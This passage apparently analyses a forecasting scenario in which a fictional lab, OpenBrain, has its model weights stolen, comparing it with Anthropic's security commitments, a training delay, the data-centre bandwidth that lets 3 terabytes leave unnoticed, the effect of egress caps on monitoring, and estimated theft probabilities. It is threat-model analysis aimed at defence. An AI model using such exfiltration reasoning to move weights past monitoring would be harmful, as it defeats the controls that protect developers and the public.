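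In the scenario, OpenBrain's security was at SL2 in early 2026 and reached SL3, enough to stop crime syndicates and insiders, by the middle of the year. Anthropic announced protections aimed at roughly SL3 in May 2025, a year earlier, but whether it met them is disputed. A forum post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, questions how well weights are protected on partners' machines, and the policy it quotes does not cover insiders working for a state, like the one the thieves had in the scenario.

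Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. At least one real developer has therefore acted earlier than OpenBrain, which in the scenario tightens security against states only after the theft. The delay also shows that Anthropic didn't think its existing security was good enough for the next model.

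The theft in the scenario depends on fast connections. The data centre can send out about 100 gigabytes a second, so 3 terabytes can leave without an obvious spike. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, the same file would take about 28 days. A working cap would force the thieves to compress the file, carry it out on a drive or take much longer, and would give the monitoring system more than two hours to react.

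The rates in this comparison can be used to estimate the probability of a theft like the one in the scenario. At 0.05 thefts a year each, there was a 31 percent chance that at least one of four leading developers would have weights stolen between April 2025 and February 2027. For the twelve weeks that remain, the chance is about 5 percent, or 19 percent using the highest rate in the range for AI companies. The chance of China in particular stealing weights from the leading company would be lower than either figure.

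If no theft is publicly reported by March 2027, that will count only weakly against the forecast. The ten people in Dean's second poll gave the US government a 47 percent chance of learning of such a theft within a month, and the government might then keep it secret.
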